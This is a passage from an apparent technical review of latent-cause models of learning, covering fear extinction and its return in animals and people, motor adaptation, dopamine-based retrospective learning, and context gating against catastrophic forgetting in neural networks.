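| 1 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 33 | 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 3 | 31 | 14 | 68 | 20 |
| 4 | 29 | 13 | 90 | 43 |

Under the plain process, more omissions slightly lower the probability of another cause, because they make the original cause look less reliable. Under the persistent process, the learner is slower to suspect a change but expects any new cause to continue, so each further omission is more evidence that a new cause has taken over. Noise also has a larger effect. After four omissions, the learner with the perfect history is 90% sure of a change, while the one with the noisy history is still undecided.

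The plain process also makes it hard to reproduce the well-known finding that extinction takes longer when the cue brought a reward only some of the time. Gershman, Blei and Niv acknowledge that their model doesn't reproduce this without further assumptions, because it doesn't represent the reward rate. The model reproduced the finding once they added a feature that differed between training and extinction.

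Gershman, Monfils and colleagues use elapsed time instead of a fixed persistence. Each earlier trial adds 1/(time since that trial) to the weight of its cause, and a new cause has weight α. With α = 0.1, the value they use, and 20 trials spaced one time unit apart, a new cause has a prior probability of 3% one unit after the last trial. This rises to 12% after a day, which they code as 20 units, and to 51% after a month, coded as 200 units. The model therefore tends to assign a contradiction that comes long after training to a new cause and leave the old memory unchanged.

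The same rule explains why an extinguished response can return after a wait. If 20 rewarded trials are followed by 20 omissions, the prior probability of the omissions' cause is at first about 5 times that of the rewards' cause. After 200 units it is only 1.1 times as high, because both sets of trials are now almost equally distant. Pisupati and colleagues use an exponentially fading memory to model people who seem to forget. With that kind of memory, the ratio wouldn't change during the wait, because a delay shrinks both weights by the same factor.

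Gershman, Monfils and colleagues conclude that recovery should never be complete, because the older cause's prior probability can approach the newer one's but not exceed it. They acknowledge a few reports of apparently complete recovery. However, their formula guarantees that the older cause won't become more probable only if the second phase had at least as many trials as the first. If 40 rewarded trials were followed by 20 omissions, the older cause would eventually be twice as probable as the newer one.

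### What counts as evidence for a new cause

The models differ in what makes them start a new memory. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish, Jensen and colleagues, 2007) combines ordinary reward learning with a process that sorts observations into states. The learner compares each observation with a stored prototype for each state and creates a new state when no prototype matches well enough. It is more likely to create one after a run of negative prediction errors, when rewards are repeatedly smaller than predicted.

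This protects what the learner knows about the light when its reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If the reward instead rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the errors are positive and the learner will probably overwrite its estimate. Redish and colleagues had noted this asymmetry as a problem, and Gershman, Blei and Niv point to evidence against it. Animals that first meet a cue without reward are later slow to learn that it predicts reward, but less so if the rewarded trials take place somewhere new. The change of place seems to separate the two lessons even though the errors are positive.

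In Gershman, Blei and Niv's model, the direction of the error doesn't matter. They simulated 20 rewarded trials in box A and 50 unrewarded ones in box B, and the learner assigned the two phases to different causes. Back in box A, it expected a reward again. In an unfamiliar box, it gave each cause some probability and still expected some reward. Redish and colleagues' model doesn't predict this because its new states start with a value of zero. When all the phases took place in one box, the response did not return. The researchers also set α to zero to imitate very young rats and rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The simulated animals then merged both phases into one cause, and their behaviour no longer depended on place.

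Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, use causes more narrowly. Their "latent states" store only links between cues and rewards, not descriptions of whole trials. A new room is therefore not evidence for a new state. It makes the learner consider all its existing states equally likely, and a long wait gradually does the same. With L states and a switching rate γ, the learner updates its belief p_l in each state by

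p_l ∝ [(1 − γ)p_l + γ/L] φ(E_l/σ)

where E_l is that state's prediction error, σ is the learner's estimate of the usual size of its errors, and φ is the bell curve. This is close to the belief calculation for two known regimes, except that the learner also has to learn the payoffs.

A separate score decides when to add a state. It rises when the existing states explain an outcome badly, falls when they explain it well and never drops below zero. With only one state, each trial adds

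½(E/σ)² − 0.6

at the published settings, and the learner adds a state when the score passes 0.2. For a light that pays half the time, E and σ are both about 0.5, so each trial lowers the score by 0.1 and chance alone never triggers a new state. For a light that pays 90% of the time, σ settles near 0.3. A single chance omission is then an error of three times σ and adds 3.9, which is far above the threshold. The bell curve treats such errors as almost impossible, although one trial in ten produces one. The false alarm does little harm at first, because the new state starts with a belief of zero, but the learner has still stored a state for a regime that doesn't exist.

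### How an old memory becomes editable

In all these models, new feedback can change an old estimate if the learner attributes the feedback to the old cause. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues use this to explain why recalling a memory sometimes makes it easier to change. If a reminder makes the old cause likely again, what the learner experiences next can change that cause's estimate.

Their learner can also update its estimates more than once between trials. After an outcome, it calculates the posterior and updates the estimates, then repeats both steps with the new estimates, for up to three passes in all. Suppose V is 0.9 after 20 rewarded trials and the light comes on a day later without a reward. At their settings, and if a new cause initially predicts no reward, the old cause has a probability of about 72% based on time and reward alone. The first update lowers V to 0.71. This makes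 the omission less surprising under the old cause, so that cause's probability rises to 79%, and the second update lowers V to 0.54. On the third pass, the probability rises to 83% and V falls to 0.40. One omission more than halves V because each update makes it easier to attribute the omission to the old cause.

The model predicts that moderate errors change old memories most. A small error leaves little to correct. A very large error makes a new cause more likely, so the learner leaves the old estimate alone. Ordinary extinction abruptly and repeatedly omits the expected outcome, so it tends to produce a second memory and leave the first one intact.

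Gershman, Monfils and colleagues also use the model to represent drugs that disrupt recently active memories. They reduce each estimate in proportion to the posterior probability of its cause. After one omission, the old cause is still the most likely, so the drug weakens the original memory. After several omissions, the new cause is the most likely, so the drug weakens the memory of extinction instead.

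### Sensitivity to the settings

The worked example depends heavily on α. With 20 rewards and one omission, the probability of a new cause is 5% at α = 0.1, 35% at α = 1 and 85% at α = 10. A higher α doesn't always bring back more of the old response. When Gershman, Monfils and colleagues raised α in one simulation of a drug experiment, the simulated animal's fear at the final test first rose, because the animal kept the earlier omission separate from the original memory. At higher values its fear fell, because the animal assigned the test itself to another new cause and expected nothing.

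The assumed rate of change and the time scale matter as much. The rate determines how the two persistent columns in the table differ from the plain ones. As for the time scale, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues count a month as only ten times as long as a day. If they counted it as thirty times as long, the prior probability of a new cause after a month would be about 75% instead of 51%. They say their results don't depend strongly on these values.

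Modellers have two answers to this kind of objection. The first is to limit how freely they adjust parameters. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues used the same learning parameters in all their simulations, although they fitted two others, which convert predictions into behaviour, to some of the data. Gershman, Blei and Niv found that letting their learner estimate α from experience made little difference, so they fixed it. The second answer is that α should vary, because individuals differ in how readily they infer new causes. Researchers can test this by fitting α to one part of a person's behaviour and checking whether it predicts another part. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitted differences in α predicted how much fear returned after extinction, and they predict that the same differences should affect how easily a reminder makes a memory editable.

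### Shortcuts in the calculation

Exact inference soon becomes impossible because the number of ways to divide trials among causes grows faster than exponentially. There are already about 52 trillion ways to divide 20 trials, so all the modellers use approximations.

Gershman, Blei and Niv use a particle filter, which keeps a sample of 3,000 possible groupings and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. This lets the learner revise its earlier inferences, which it could not do if it had committed to a single grouping. In their example, someone who comes home to a flooded house assumes that it rained, but after hearing that the day was hot and dry, considers that firefighters may have sprayed the house.

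Gershman, Monfils and colleagues use a simpler method that permanently assigns each past trial to its most probable cause. The light example shows how this can go wrong. With the persistent prior and 20 rewarded trials, the first omission has a 5% probability of coming from a new cause, so the learner assigns it to the old one. That assignment lowers the probability of a new cause to 3% for the second omission and 2% for the third, and the learner never starts a new memory. The full calculation reaches 68% by the third omission. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues report that in their simulations the shortcut tended to produce much the same groupings as more elaborate methods. Their model differs from this example in its likelihoods and its treatment of time, so both results can be right, but the shortcut isn't safe in general.

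It is hard to say whether a poor approximation is a fault in a model of behaviour, since animals and people must approximate too. Gershman, Blei and Niv use 3,000 particles, enough for their predictions to match those of any accurate method, and they don't claim that brains run particle filters. They leave open whether a learner with very few particles would explain some limits on behaviour.

Memory demands also increase. Under the Chinese restaurant process with α = 1, the learner expects about 3.6 causes in 20 trials, 7.5 in a thousand and 14 in a million, and the number keeps growing. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues suggest that a learner can often ignore causes from the distant past, because the prior gives them very little weight. This saves computation but gives up the model's main advantage, because a learner that has dropped a cause can't recognise it when it returns. Cochran and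 Cisler's learner stores only the current estimates for each state, so its memory demands grow with the number of states, not trials, but it too needs some limit if false alarms keep adding states.

### Fitting results that are already known

Although the model can always add another cause, its prior favours a small number of causes unless the data justify more. This is how Gershman, Blei and Niv answer the objection that such a model could explain anything. A new cause is also at a disadvantage because it has no history to sharpen its predictions. These constraints discourage the learner from inventing too many causes, but they don't stop a researcher from choosing the features, priors and settings after seeing the results.

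Cochran and Cisler compared their model with rival models by simulating 11 effects from experiments on learning. Their model reproduced all 11, Redish and colleagues' model and the 2017 model each reproduced four, and a relative of the 2010 model reproduced one. But Cochran and Cisler held every model's settings fixed and did not check whether other settings would have helped the rivals. They also found that some of their model's successes depended on how they coded the rewards and on extra terms for pairs of cues, including one they needed to match a particular experiment. They recommend further study of whether people and animals learn in this way.

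The comparison conflicts with earlier simulations of the same model. In simulations by Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, fear returns after a delay. Cochran and Cisler used the same α, learning rate and reward variance, but report that the 2017 model fails to produce a stronger return after a delay. Both results could be correct, because the two groups simulated different sequences of trials. A "yes" or "no" for each model therefore doesn't show how much the result depends on the details of the simulation.

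Failed replications raise the same difficulty. Two influential studies, one in rats and one in people, found that a single reminder of a cue 10 to 60 minutes before extinction reduced the later return of fear. In the 2017 model, this happens because the learner makes extra passes between the reminder and extinction. These passes weaken the old estimate enough for the learner to attribute the later omissions to the old cause. Several other groups failed to find the effect. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues reply that the model predicts some of those failures. One group waited 29 days instead of one before the reminder, and in the model, older memories are harder to change. Another group used boxes in different rooms for training and extinction, which makes the learner more likely to infer a new cause.

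The first explanation has independent support, because another group made a direct comparison and found younger memories easier to modify. The second is weaker, because the modellers coded the similar box as 0.8 and the different one as 0 even though, as they acknowledge, the experiment had not varied similarity systematically. They also say that the model does not cover other differences between the studies, such as the pitch of the tone.

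Pisupati and colleagues likewise adjusted their model's parameters by hand to match three groups of people they had already identified. Their simulations show that different assumptions about change can produce the three patterns of behaviour, but not that the model could have predicted each person's pattern.

Other explanations don't involve latent causes. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) build on the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which all the cues present share one prediction error. In their account, the surroundings during extinction become a safety signal, which keeps the learner from completely erasing the threat. Suppose a light predicts 0.9 and then appears in a new room without its outcome. If the light and the room learn at the same rate, they settle at 0.45 and −0.45, which add up to zero. Outside that room, the light alone predicts 0.45, so half of the old expectation has survived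 without a separate context, much like the hidden facts in the last section.

The return of a response is therefore a poor test of latent-cause models, but they also make more specific predictions. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues predict that giving animals another task between the reminder and extinction should stop the reminder from working, because the task would interrupt the extra passes. Cochran and Cisler suggest testing whether people learn about a state half as fast when they consider two states equally likely.

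## What animals and people keep when rewards change

Latent-cause models predict that an animal can stop responding to a cue and still keep the memory behind the response. Experimenters test this by extinguishing a response, changing one thing and seeing whether the response comes back.

### Four ways a lost response returns

A rat that has learned that a tone precedes a shock will stop freezing if it hears the tone many times without the shock. Four well-known effects show that the rat still keeps some of the earlier lesson. If it learned by the single-number rule, it would keep none, because V would have fallen to about zero.

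In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after a wait. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which groups of rats waited between 0 and 14 days after extinction. Rats that waited longer feared the tone more. They heard no tones in their home cages, so a single-number learner would have had nothing to learn from and V would have stayed at zero.

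In renewal, the response returns when the animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction happened. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that this can be the original training place or a new one. A learner with a separate V for each place would respond again in the original place but not in a new one, where it would have no reason to expect a shock.

In reinstatement, the response returns after the animal receives a shock without the tone. The single-number rule changes V only on trials with the tone, so a shock alone can't raise V. This evidence is a little weaker, because the shock may also make the animal afraid of the box. In *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted a latent-cause model to individual mice. In their example mouse, the shock made the original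 causes more probable, but it also strengthened the link between the box and shocks under another cause.

When the tone and shock occur together again, the animal relearns the response faster than it first learned it. This rapid reacquisition shows savings, which the single-number learner doesn't have. But a relearning test involves both old memory and new learning, which are hard to separate.

Together, these effects rule out a learner that stores only one estimate per cue. They don't show that animals infer contexts, because the safety-signal account from the last section also leaves part of the old expectation in place and predicts spontaneous recovery if the safety signal fades with time.

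### Removing the shocks gradually

If large prediction errors start a new memory, a series of small ones might change the old memory instead. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, 2013) tested this in rats that had received three pairings of a tone and a shock. The next day, every rat heard 24 tones. One group received no shocks. A gradual group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reverse group received them with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before stopping. The gradual and reverse schedules differ only in the position of one shock.

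In one experiment with 47 rats, the researchers tested for fear 30 days later. In another with 32 rats, they gave two shocks without the tone and tested for fear the next day. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

| Schedule | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After shocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
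| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The second experiment gives the clearer result. Fear in the gradual group rose by 6 points after the shocks, compared with 41 and 33 points in the other two groups. Some of this difference may come from fear of the box, because the gradual group also froze less before the tone began. In the first experiment, the gradual group ended only 6 points below the group that had received no shocks, and part of its apparent improvement came from starting higher.

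In a *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test and corrected the statistics. In the new analysis, fear rose on the day after extinction in both the gradual and reverse groups, but not in the group without shocks. The result at 30 days still held, but the rise on the first day makes it harder to argue that gradual extinction simply weakened the old memory.

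A latent-cause theory inspired the experiment, but the original model couldn't reproduce the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, added several assumptions that let the model reproduce this difference. For example, between sessions the learner commits to the most probable grouping of its trials, and it learns faster from shocks than from their absence. They tuned the model's settings to match the results, and it still predicts only the differences between groups, not the amount of freezing. The experiment therefore supports the general idea more than it supports any particular model.

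Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. Rats first learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliamp shock. Over the next three days, one group received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamps with the tone, followed by tones alone. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats that had undergone ordinary extinction.

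In further experiments, giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not protect against the return of fear, and neither did switching straight to the weakest shock. The steady decline in shock strength therefore seems to matter, but each group had only about eight rats and the benefit did not always appear in the same test. In two experiments it was significant after a shock alone but not after a wait, and in another the reverse was true.

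The benefit also depended on where and when extinction took place. When it was done in a different box from the original training, or began three weeks after training instead of one day, gradual extinction led to more fear at the final test than ordinary extinction. Cochran and Cisler's model does not predict this, because in that model a new place or a delay can't start a new state. The results fit models in which surroundings and elapsed time also count as evidence for a new cause. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the rats stored their experiences of the tone and shock in more than one memory. If the weaker shocks went into a new memory, both memories would predict a shock.

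Results in people are mixed. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 108 people received the same three schedules the rats had received in 2013. It could not test the prediction properly because neither the gradual nor the reverse group lost its fear response during extinction. Some participants may have worked out the pattern of shocks. The paper also reviews earlier studies. One found that people relearned to expect chocolate mousse more slowly after gradual extinction, but their desire for it and their salivation did not change. Another team found no benefit in three experiments with 339 people in total.

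A simpler account could also explain part of the effect. In ordinary training, one shock follows another, so each shock signals that more are coming. Occasional shocks during extinction break this pattern, so a later shock may arouse less fear even if the old memory is intact. But this doesn't easily explain why the gradual schedule worked better than the reverse one, since both broke the pattern with the same number of shocks.

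### Changing a movement without changing a memory

In 2021, James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert developed COIN (short for "contextual inference"), a latent-cause model of movement. They used it to separate two ways behaviour can adapt. A person can change a stored motor memory, or change how much each existing memory contributes to the next movement.

*The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* illustrates context inference with the example of a person about to lift an object of unknown weight. The person may have learned one context for heavy objects and another for light ones, and uses the object's size and texture to judge which applies. The COIN model infers the context, then adapts its memories, then selects an action.

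Each context k has its own estimate x_k of some property of the world, such as the force on the hand. As *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* explains, COIN weights its updates by each context's probability, as the models in the last section do, and sets the movement by a weighted sum:

movement = Σ p_k x_k

Suppose someone has learned to resist a rightward push of 10 units and a leftward push of 10 units, which COIN stores as +10 and −10. If the person gives the rightward context a probability of 0.1 and the leftward context 0.9, the planned correction is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10, or −8. If a cue raises the probability of the rightward context to 0.9, the correction becomes +8. Behaviour changes by 16 units, although both memories stay the same.

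Suppose the next push is 12 units to the right, which makes the first context 99% probable. If each memory corrects a fifth of its error, weighted by the probability of its context, the first estimate rises by only about 0.4. An experimenter who saw the large change in behaviour might think the person had learned very quickly, even though most of the change came from recognising the situation.

Heald and colleagues tested this with a robotic handle that pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. People learned to resist a push in one direction, then briefly practised against the opposite push. When the robot then held their movements straight to prevent errors, they began to resist the first push again. Reintroducing that push for two trials also brought back the old response, an effect known as evoked recovery. In another experiment, the effect of a single trial on later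 movements depended on which context the cues and the push suggested.

Spontaneous recovery alone doesn't favour COIN over simpler models. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* points out that a model with several memories that learn and forget at different rates can also produce it. A fast memory of the second push fades during the wait, while a slow memory of the first remains. Such models can also explain savings. Evoked recovery is better evidence for context inference, because two trials may be enough to recognise a familiar force even if they are too few to relearn how to resist it.

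### Learning two story patterns in blocks

A learner that keeps separate contexts should also cope with a training order that makes a standard network forget. Beukers, Collin and colleagues tested this in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024), using schemas, which are learned patterns of how events usually unfold.

*Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which people followed short stories set in a café or a bar and chose which of two events would come next. The same events appeared in both places but in different orders. For example, event 3 led to event 6 in the café and to event 5 in the bar. People could see where each story took place, but nobody told them that the place determined the order.

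People in blocked training saw many stories from one place before moving to the other, while those in interleaved training saw the places alternate from one story to the next. The final test mixed stories from both places at random, and people who had trained in blocks did much better. A standard recurrent network, which carries information forward from one event to the next, instead did better with interleaved training. Blocked training made it overwrite the first schema, whereas interleaving gave it regular practice at both, much as replay does.

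A latent-cause model reproduced the human result when it was set to assign a high probability to the current context continuing. This setting helps during a long block, but when the context changes after every story, it makes the learner more likely to mix the two patterns. LCNet, a neural network covered in the next section, also reproduced the human result.

The finding is good evidence that people can learn a conflicting pattern without losing the first one, but weaker evidence that new memories start in a particular way, because the modellers chose settings that favoured long contexts. Learning in blocks isn't always better than interleaving. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* notes that people learn painting styles, natural categories, mathematics and simple motor skills better when examples are interleaved, and finds that the best order also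 depends on the learner's strategy. Interleaving may help people compare categories, while blocks may help them notice that a familiar event is now followed by something different.

### A memory of what comes before a reward

All these accounts assume that animals learn what follows a cue. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that animals instead learn what came before a reward. If they are right, an animal can keep an old lesson through extinction without inferring a hidden context. Their paper is a preprint, released in January 2026 before peer review.

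The model, called ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency of causal relations"), calculates the expected reward from Bayes' rule:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The term on the left is the probability that a reward will follow the cue. P(cue ← reward) is the probability that the cue came before a reward, the part the animal stores as its memory. The remaining fraction compares how often rewards and cues occur.

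Suppose a light comes on 100 times and 90 rewards follow, with no rewards at any other time. Every reward comes after the light, so the memory is 1. The ratio of rewards to lights is 0.9, and the animal expects a reward with probability 0.9. During ordinary extinction, the ratio falls to zero, so the animal stops expecting rewards. But the animal updates the memory only when a reward arrives, so the memory stays at 1. When rewards return, only the ratio has to recover.

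The memory weakens if rewards arrive without the light. In a simplified version, let M be the memory and c be 1 if the light came before a reward and 0 if it didn't. After each reward, the animal makes the update

M ← M + a(c − M)

If a is 0.1, twenty rewards without the light reduce M from 1 to 0.12. Even if rewards then return to their old rate, the animal at first expects one after the light with a probability of only about 0.11. Jeong and colleagues call this retrospective extinction. It uses the single-number rule, but the update happens at each reward instead of at each cue.

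### What four groups of mice relearned

The main experiments used two tones, A and B. During training, a drop of sucrose followed each tone half the time, and the mice learned to lick before it arrived. Jeong and colleagues then extinguished the response to A in different ways, as the table shows. Afterwards, the mice heard both tones without sucrose until they had stopped responding to B too. Finally, sucrose again followed each tone half the time.

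| Group | How the response to A was extinguished | Relearning of A | Relearning of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A without sucrose | Fast | Fast |
| G2 | A without sucrose, mixed with B, which still paid half the time | Slow | Fast |
| G3 | Five days of A without sucrose, then days of B, which still paid half the time | Slow | Fast |
| G4 | A without sucrose, then sucrose with no tone | Slow | Slow |

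G1 mice began licking to A again within a few trials, much sooner than in their original training. G2 mice took about as long as they had the first time. In Jeong and colleagues' examples, a G1 mouse licked in anticipation on the first day of relearning, while a G2 mouse began on the fourth.

Seven of the 19 G2 mice never started again during the experiment. That is about 37%, though Jeong and colleagues report 40%. No G1 mouse failed in this way. Erasure alone doesn't explain the result, because a mouse with no memory of A should learn like a beginner, and all these mice had learned A as beginners. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the mice were reluctant to trust a link that had already failed once. If so, the mice remembered something about the earlier training, and part of the slow relearning may come from remembering that the link had failed rather than from forgetting the link.

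The researchers also tested the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. In ANCCR, dopamine released at a reward lets the animal update its memory of what came before. The researchers repeated the G2 procedure, but used a laser to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B. These mice still drank the sucrose normally, but they later relearned A quickly, as G1 had. Control mice, which received the same laser light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it, relearned A more slowly than they had first learned it.

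Simpler versions of the procedure gave similar results with alcohol and with shocks. In another experiment, rats learned one cue for sucrose and another for food pellets. Delivering one of these rewards without its cue impaired recovery of the response to that cue only, so the treatment did not just make the animals less responsive in general. However, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that responses came back in a similar experiment on pigeons. They also report that recreational cocaine users took less of the drug in the year after receiving it in a hospital research setting, but describe this evidence as preliminary.

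### Why the third group is the critical test

The difference between G1 and G2 doesn't rule out latent causes. Jeong and colleagues found that two Bayesian versions did not reproduce it, but Redish and colleagues' model did. In that model, the continuing rewards after B in G2 make the sessions resemble the original training, so the learner stays in its old state and the missing rewards after A lower the old estimate. In G1 there are no rewards, so the learner moves to a new state and keeps the old estimate. The same model did not reproduce the effect of suppressing dopamine, although Jeong and colleagues accept that this could be due to details of their implementation.

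In G3, the two kinds of event happened at different times. For the first five days, its mice had the same experience as G1's and stopped responding to A. If they had opened a new context by then, as the latent-cause explanation of G1 requires, their old estimate for A was preserved. They did not hear A in the later sessions with B, so they got no new evidence about what follows it. A latent-cause learner of this kind should therefore relearn A quickly, like G1.

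ANCCR predicts slow relearning of A, because every reward in the later sessions came after B, not A. The mice did relearn A slowly, although the rewards that seem to have caused this came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A. They relearned B quickly, so they had not become slower at relearning in general. In G4, where the later rewards came after neither tone, the mice relearned both slowly. These results are a serious problem for any model in which the context inferred during extinction permanently determines what happens to the old memory.

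### How latent-cause theorists could reply

No published response to the preprint appears to be indexed in PubMed. Latent-cause theorists' best reply is probably that their models don't have to fix the context during extinction. In the version by Gershman, Blei and Niv, the learner can revise its earlier groupings when it gets new evidence. When G3 mice found that reward still followed B, they might have concluded that the original regime had never ended and that only A had changed. They would then have attributed the missing rewards after A to the original cause, which would have lowered that cause's reward estimate for A but not for B. The two Bayesian models that Jeong and colleagues simulated can't regroup past trials. Theorists would still have to show by simulation that a model with this ability fits all four groups.

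Another reply is that a latent cause can predict cues as well as rewards, as in the 2017 model of Gershman and colleagues. Suppose a mouse attributes 100 trials with A and 100 with B to the same cause, so that half of that cause's trials include A. After 200 more rewarded trials with B, only a quarter do. When A returns, the old cause seems less likely, so the mouse relies less on its old estimate even though that estimate is intact. Rewards without any tone would have the same effect on both cues, which fits G4. But this reply fails if the mouse assigns A and B to separate causes, and it also needs an explanation for why the return of rewards after A didn't soon make the old cause likely again.

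Latent-cause theorists could also explain the dopamine result. The laser reduced the mice's responses to both tones, which Jeong and colleagues interpret as a fall in the estimated size of the reward. If the mice valued the sucrose very little, their sessions would have resembled those of G1, in which a latent-cause learner is expected to protect the old memory.

ANCCR needs extra assumptions too. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues reported that rewards without any cue weakened an existing response to a cue more than rewards after a different cue did. They argued that this supports the view that animals learn what follows a cue. Jeong and colleagues reply that animals treat cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, so a reward after one cue helps protect the response to the other. They cite signs of this in both sets of data, but the basic model doesn't include this assumption.

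Whichever theory is right about G3, "erasure" may be too strong a word. Another experiment in the same preprint suggests that relearning can be slow even when the memory is intact. After ordinary extinction, which Jeong and colleagues believe preserves the memory, they suppressed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, for five seconds after each reward. The mice relearned the response much more slowly until the suppression stopped. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update the estimated rate of reward. If the mice in G2 and G3 had a similar problem accessing the memory, it would be hard to distinguish from erasure by relearning speed alone.

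## Artificial systems that switch between contexts

The designers of an artificial system have to specify how it keeps two lessons apart, whereas researchers studying an animal can only infer this from its behaviour. The design has to determine which context applies at each moment, what the context controls and which parameters new feedback may change.

A design can get some of these right and still fail. The earlier network that predicts w₀ + w₁c for the light always received the right context c (0 in the good regime, 1 in the bad one), but it lost its old prediction because training in the bad regime changed both weights. If that training can change only w₁, w₀ stays at 0.9, w₁ settles at −0.8 and both predictions are correct.

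If the good regime returns but the system leaves c at 1, it predicts 0.1, and further training raises w₁ back to 0. The system has then overwritten what it had learned about the bad regime, although w₀ never changed.

The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | What the context does | What new feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Selects one network | The selected network only |
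| Gated units | Switches off most of the units | Weights attached to the remaining units |
| Context vector | Adds an input to a shared network | The shared weights and those that carry the vector |
| Recurrent memory | Exists only as activity in the network | All the weights |
| In-context learning | Comes from a record of recent experience | No weights, only the record |

Many systems receive an external label that identifies the context. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that methods with a separate output layer or set of units for each task often assume that the network always has access to the task's identity, and describes inferring that identity as difficult. Experiments with labels are still useful because they test how well a system retains what it learns without also requiring it to detect the context.

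### Switching off most of a network

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, trained a network on 100 tasks in sequence. Each task used the MNIST digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order. For each task, the researchers randomly chose 80% of the units in both hidden layers and set their outputs to zero whenever the network worked on that task. These units had no effect on the network's answer, so training on that task did not change their weights.

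They compared this gating with two other ways of using the label. One gave it to the network as an extra input. The other also split the network into five subnetworks, each handling 20 tasks. They repeated the comparison on 100 tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task had ten new categories, and the network reused the same ten output units for them. The table shows average accuracy on all 100 tasks at the end, in per cent, with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

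| What the label does | Digits, no EWC | Digits, EWC | Photographs, no EWC | Photographs, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 19.1 | 70.8 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| Extra input | – | 87.3 | – | 44.4 |
| Extra input and choice of subnetwork | – | 91.4 | – | 42.5 |
| Gating | 61.4 | 95.4 | 28.1 | 52.4 |

For comparison, networks tested only on the task they had just learned scored about 98% on the digits and 56.5% on the photographs. EWC alone scored barely above chance on the photographs, because the network received no label indicating what its output units currently represented.

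With gating alone, average accuracy fell from 97.1% after ten digit tasks to 61.4% after 100. Overlap between the random sets of active units explains much of this drop. A weight between the two hidden layers is used only when the units at both ends are active, which happens in 4% of tasks (0.2 × 0.2). After nine more tasks, 69% of the first task's weights between these layers (0.96⁹) would still be untouched, but after 99 more, fewer than 2% would be.

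Weight protection limits the damage to the weights that tasks share, and gating leaves more unimportant weights free for new learning. Masse and colleagues measured this with synaptic intelligence, a method like EWC that scores each weight's importance during training. With gating, the weights between the hidden layers moved nearly seven times as far during a new task, but their movement was about a sixth as large when multiplied by each weight's importance. After 500 digit tasks, accuracy was 90.7% with gating and 54.9% without it. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) also concludes that gating works well only when combined with other methods such as weight protection.

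Another experiment by Masse and colleagues included a direct conflict between tasks. A recurrent network learned 20 tasks in sequence. One required an eye movement in the direction of moving dots, and another required a movement in the opposite direction. With weight protection and the label as an extra input, the network averaged 80.0%, and its lowest score on any task was 43.1%. Using weight protection with gating instead raised the average to 98.2% and the lowest score to 92.9%. Gating can therefore keep contradictory rules apart, at least when someone supplies the label.

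With only two tasks, gating may prevent forgetting without weight protection. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, the researchers set a network's gates by hand so that each hidden unit received a positive input in one task and a negative input in the other. The network no longer forgot the first task when it trained on the second. This fits the overlap calculation, since the two tasks used largely different units.

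Because the gates are random, a new task gets no special access to the units that learned something relevant to it. Masse and colleagues say that their method probably doesn't let old learning speed up new learning, and that it can't identify the current context by itself.

### One network per context or one for all

Lu and colleagues use the example of someone who learns Norwegian and then Swedish to show why sharing knowledge between contexts is useful. The word for "water" is "vann" in Norwegian and "vatten" in Swedish, so the learner has to store the two separately. The word for "book" is "bok" in both, so a learner who kept the languages completely apart would have to learn it twice.

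Structured Event Memory (SEM), an earlier latent-cause model, starts a new neural network whenever it infers a new cause and trains only the network for the current cause. Lu and colleagues' LCNet infers causes by the same method but uses one network for all of them. Each cause has its own context vector, a list of random numbers that feeds into the network's hidden layer.

Random vectors reduce interference because long ones are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a vector c reaches the hidden layer through weights V. If training in context k sends an error signal δ to the hidden layer, gradient descent changes V by −ηδc_kᵀ. In another context j, this shifts the input to the hidden layer by

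−ηδ(c_k · c_j)

which is close to zero when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The other weights in the network have no such protection, so changes to them affect every context. That helps when the contexts share a rule and does harm when they don't.

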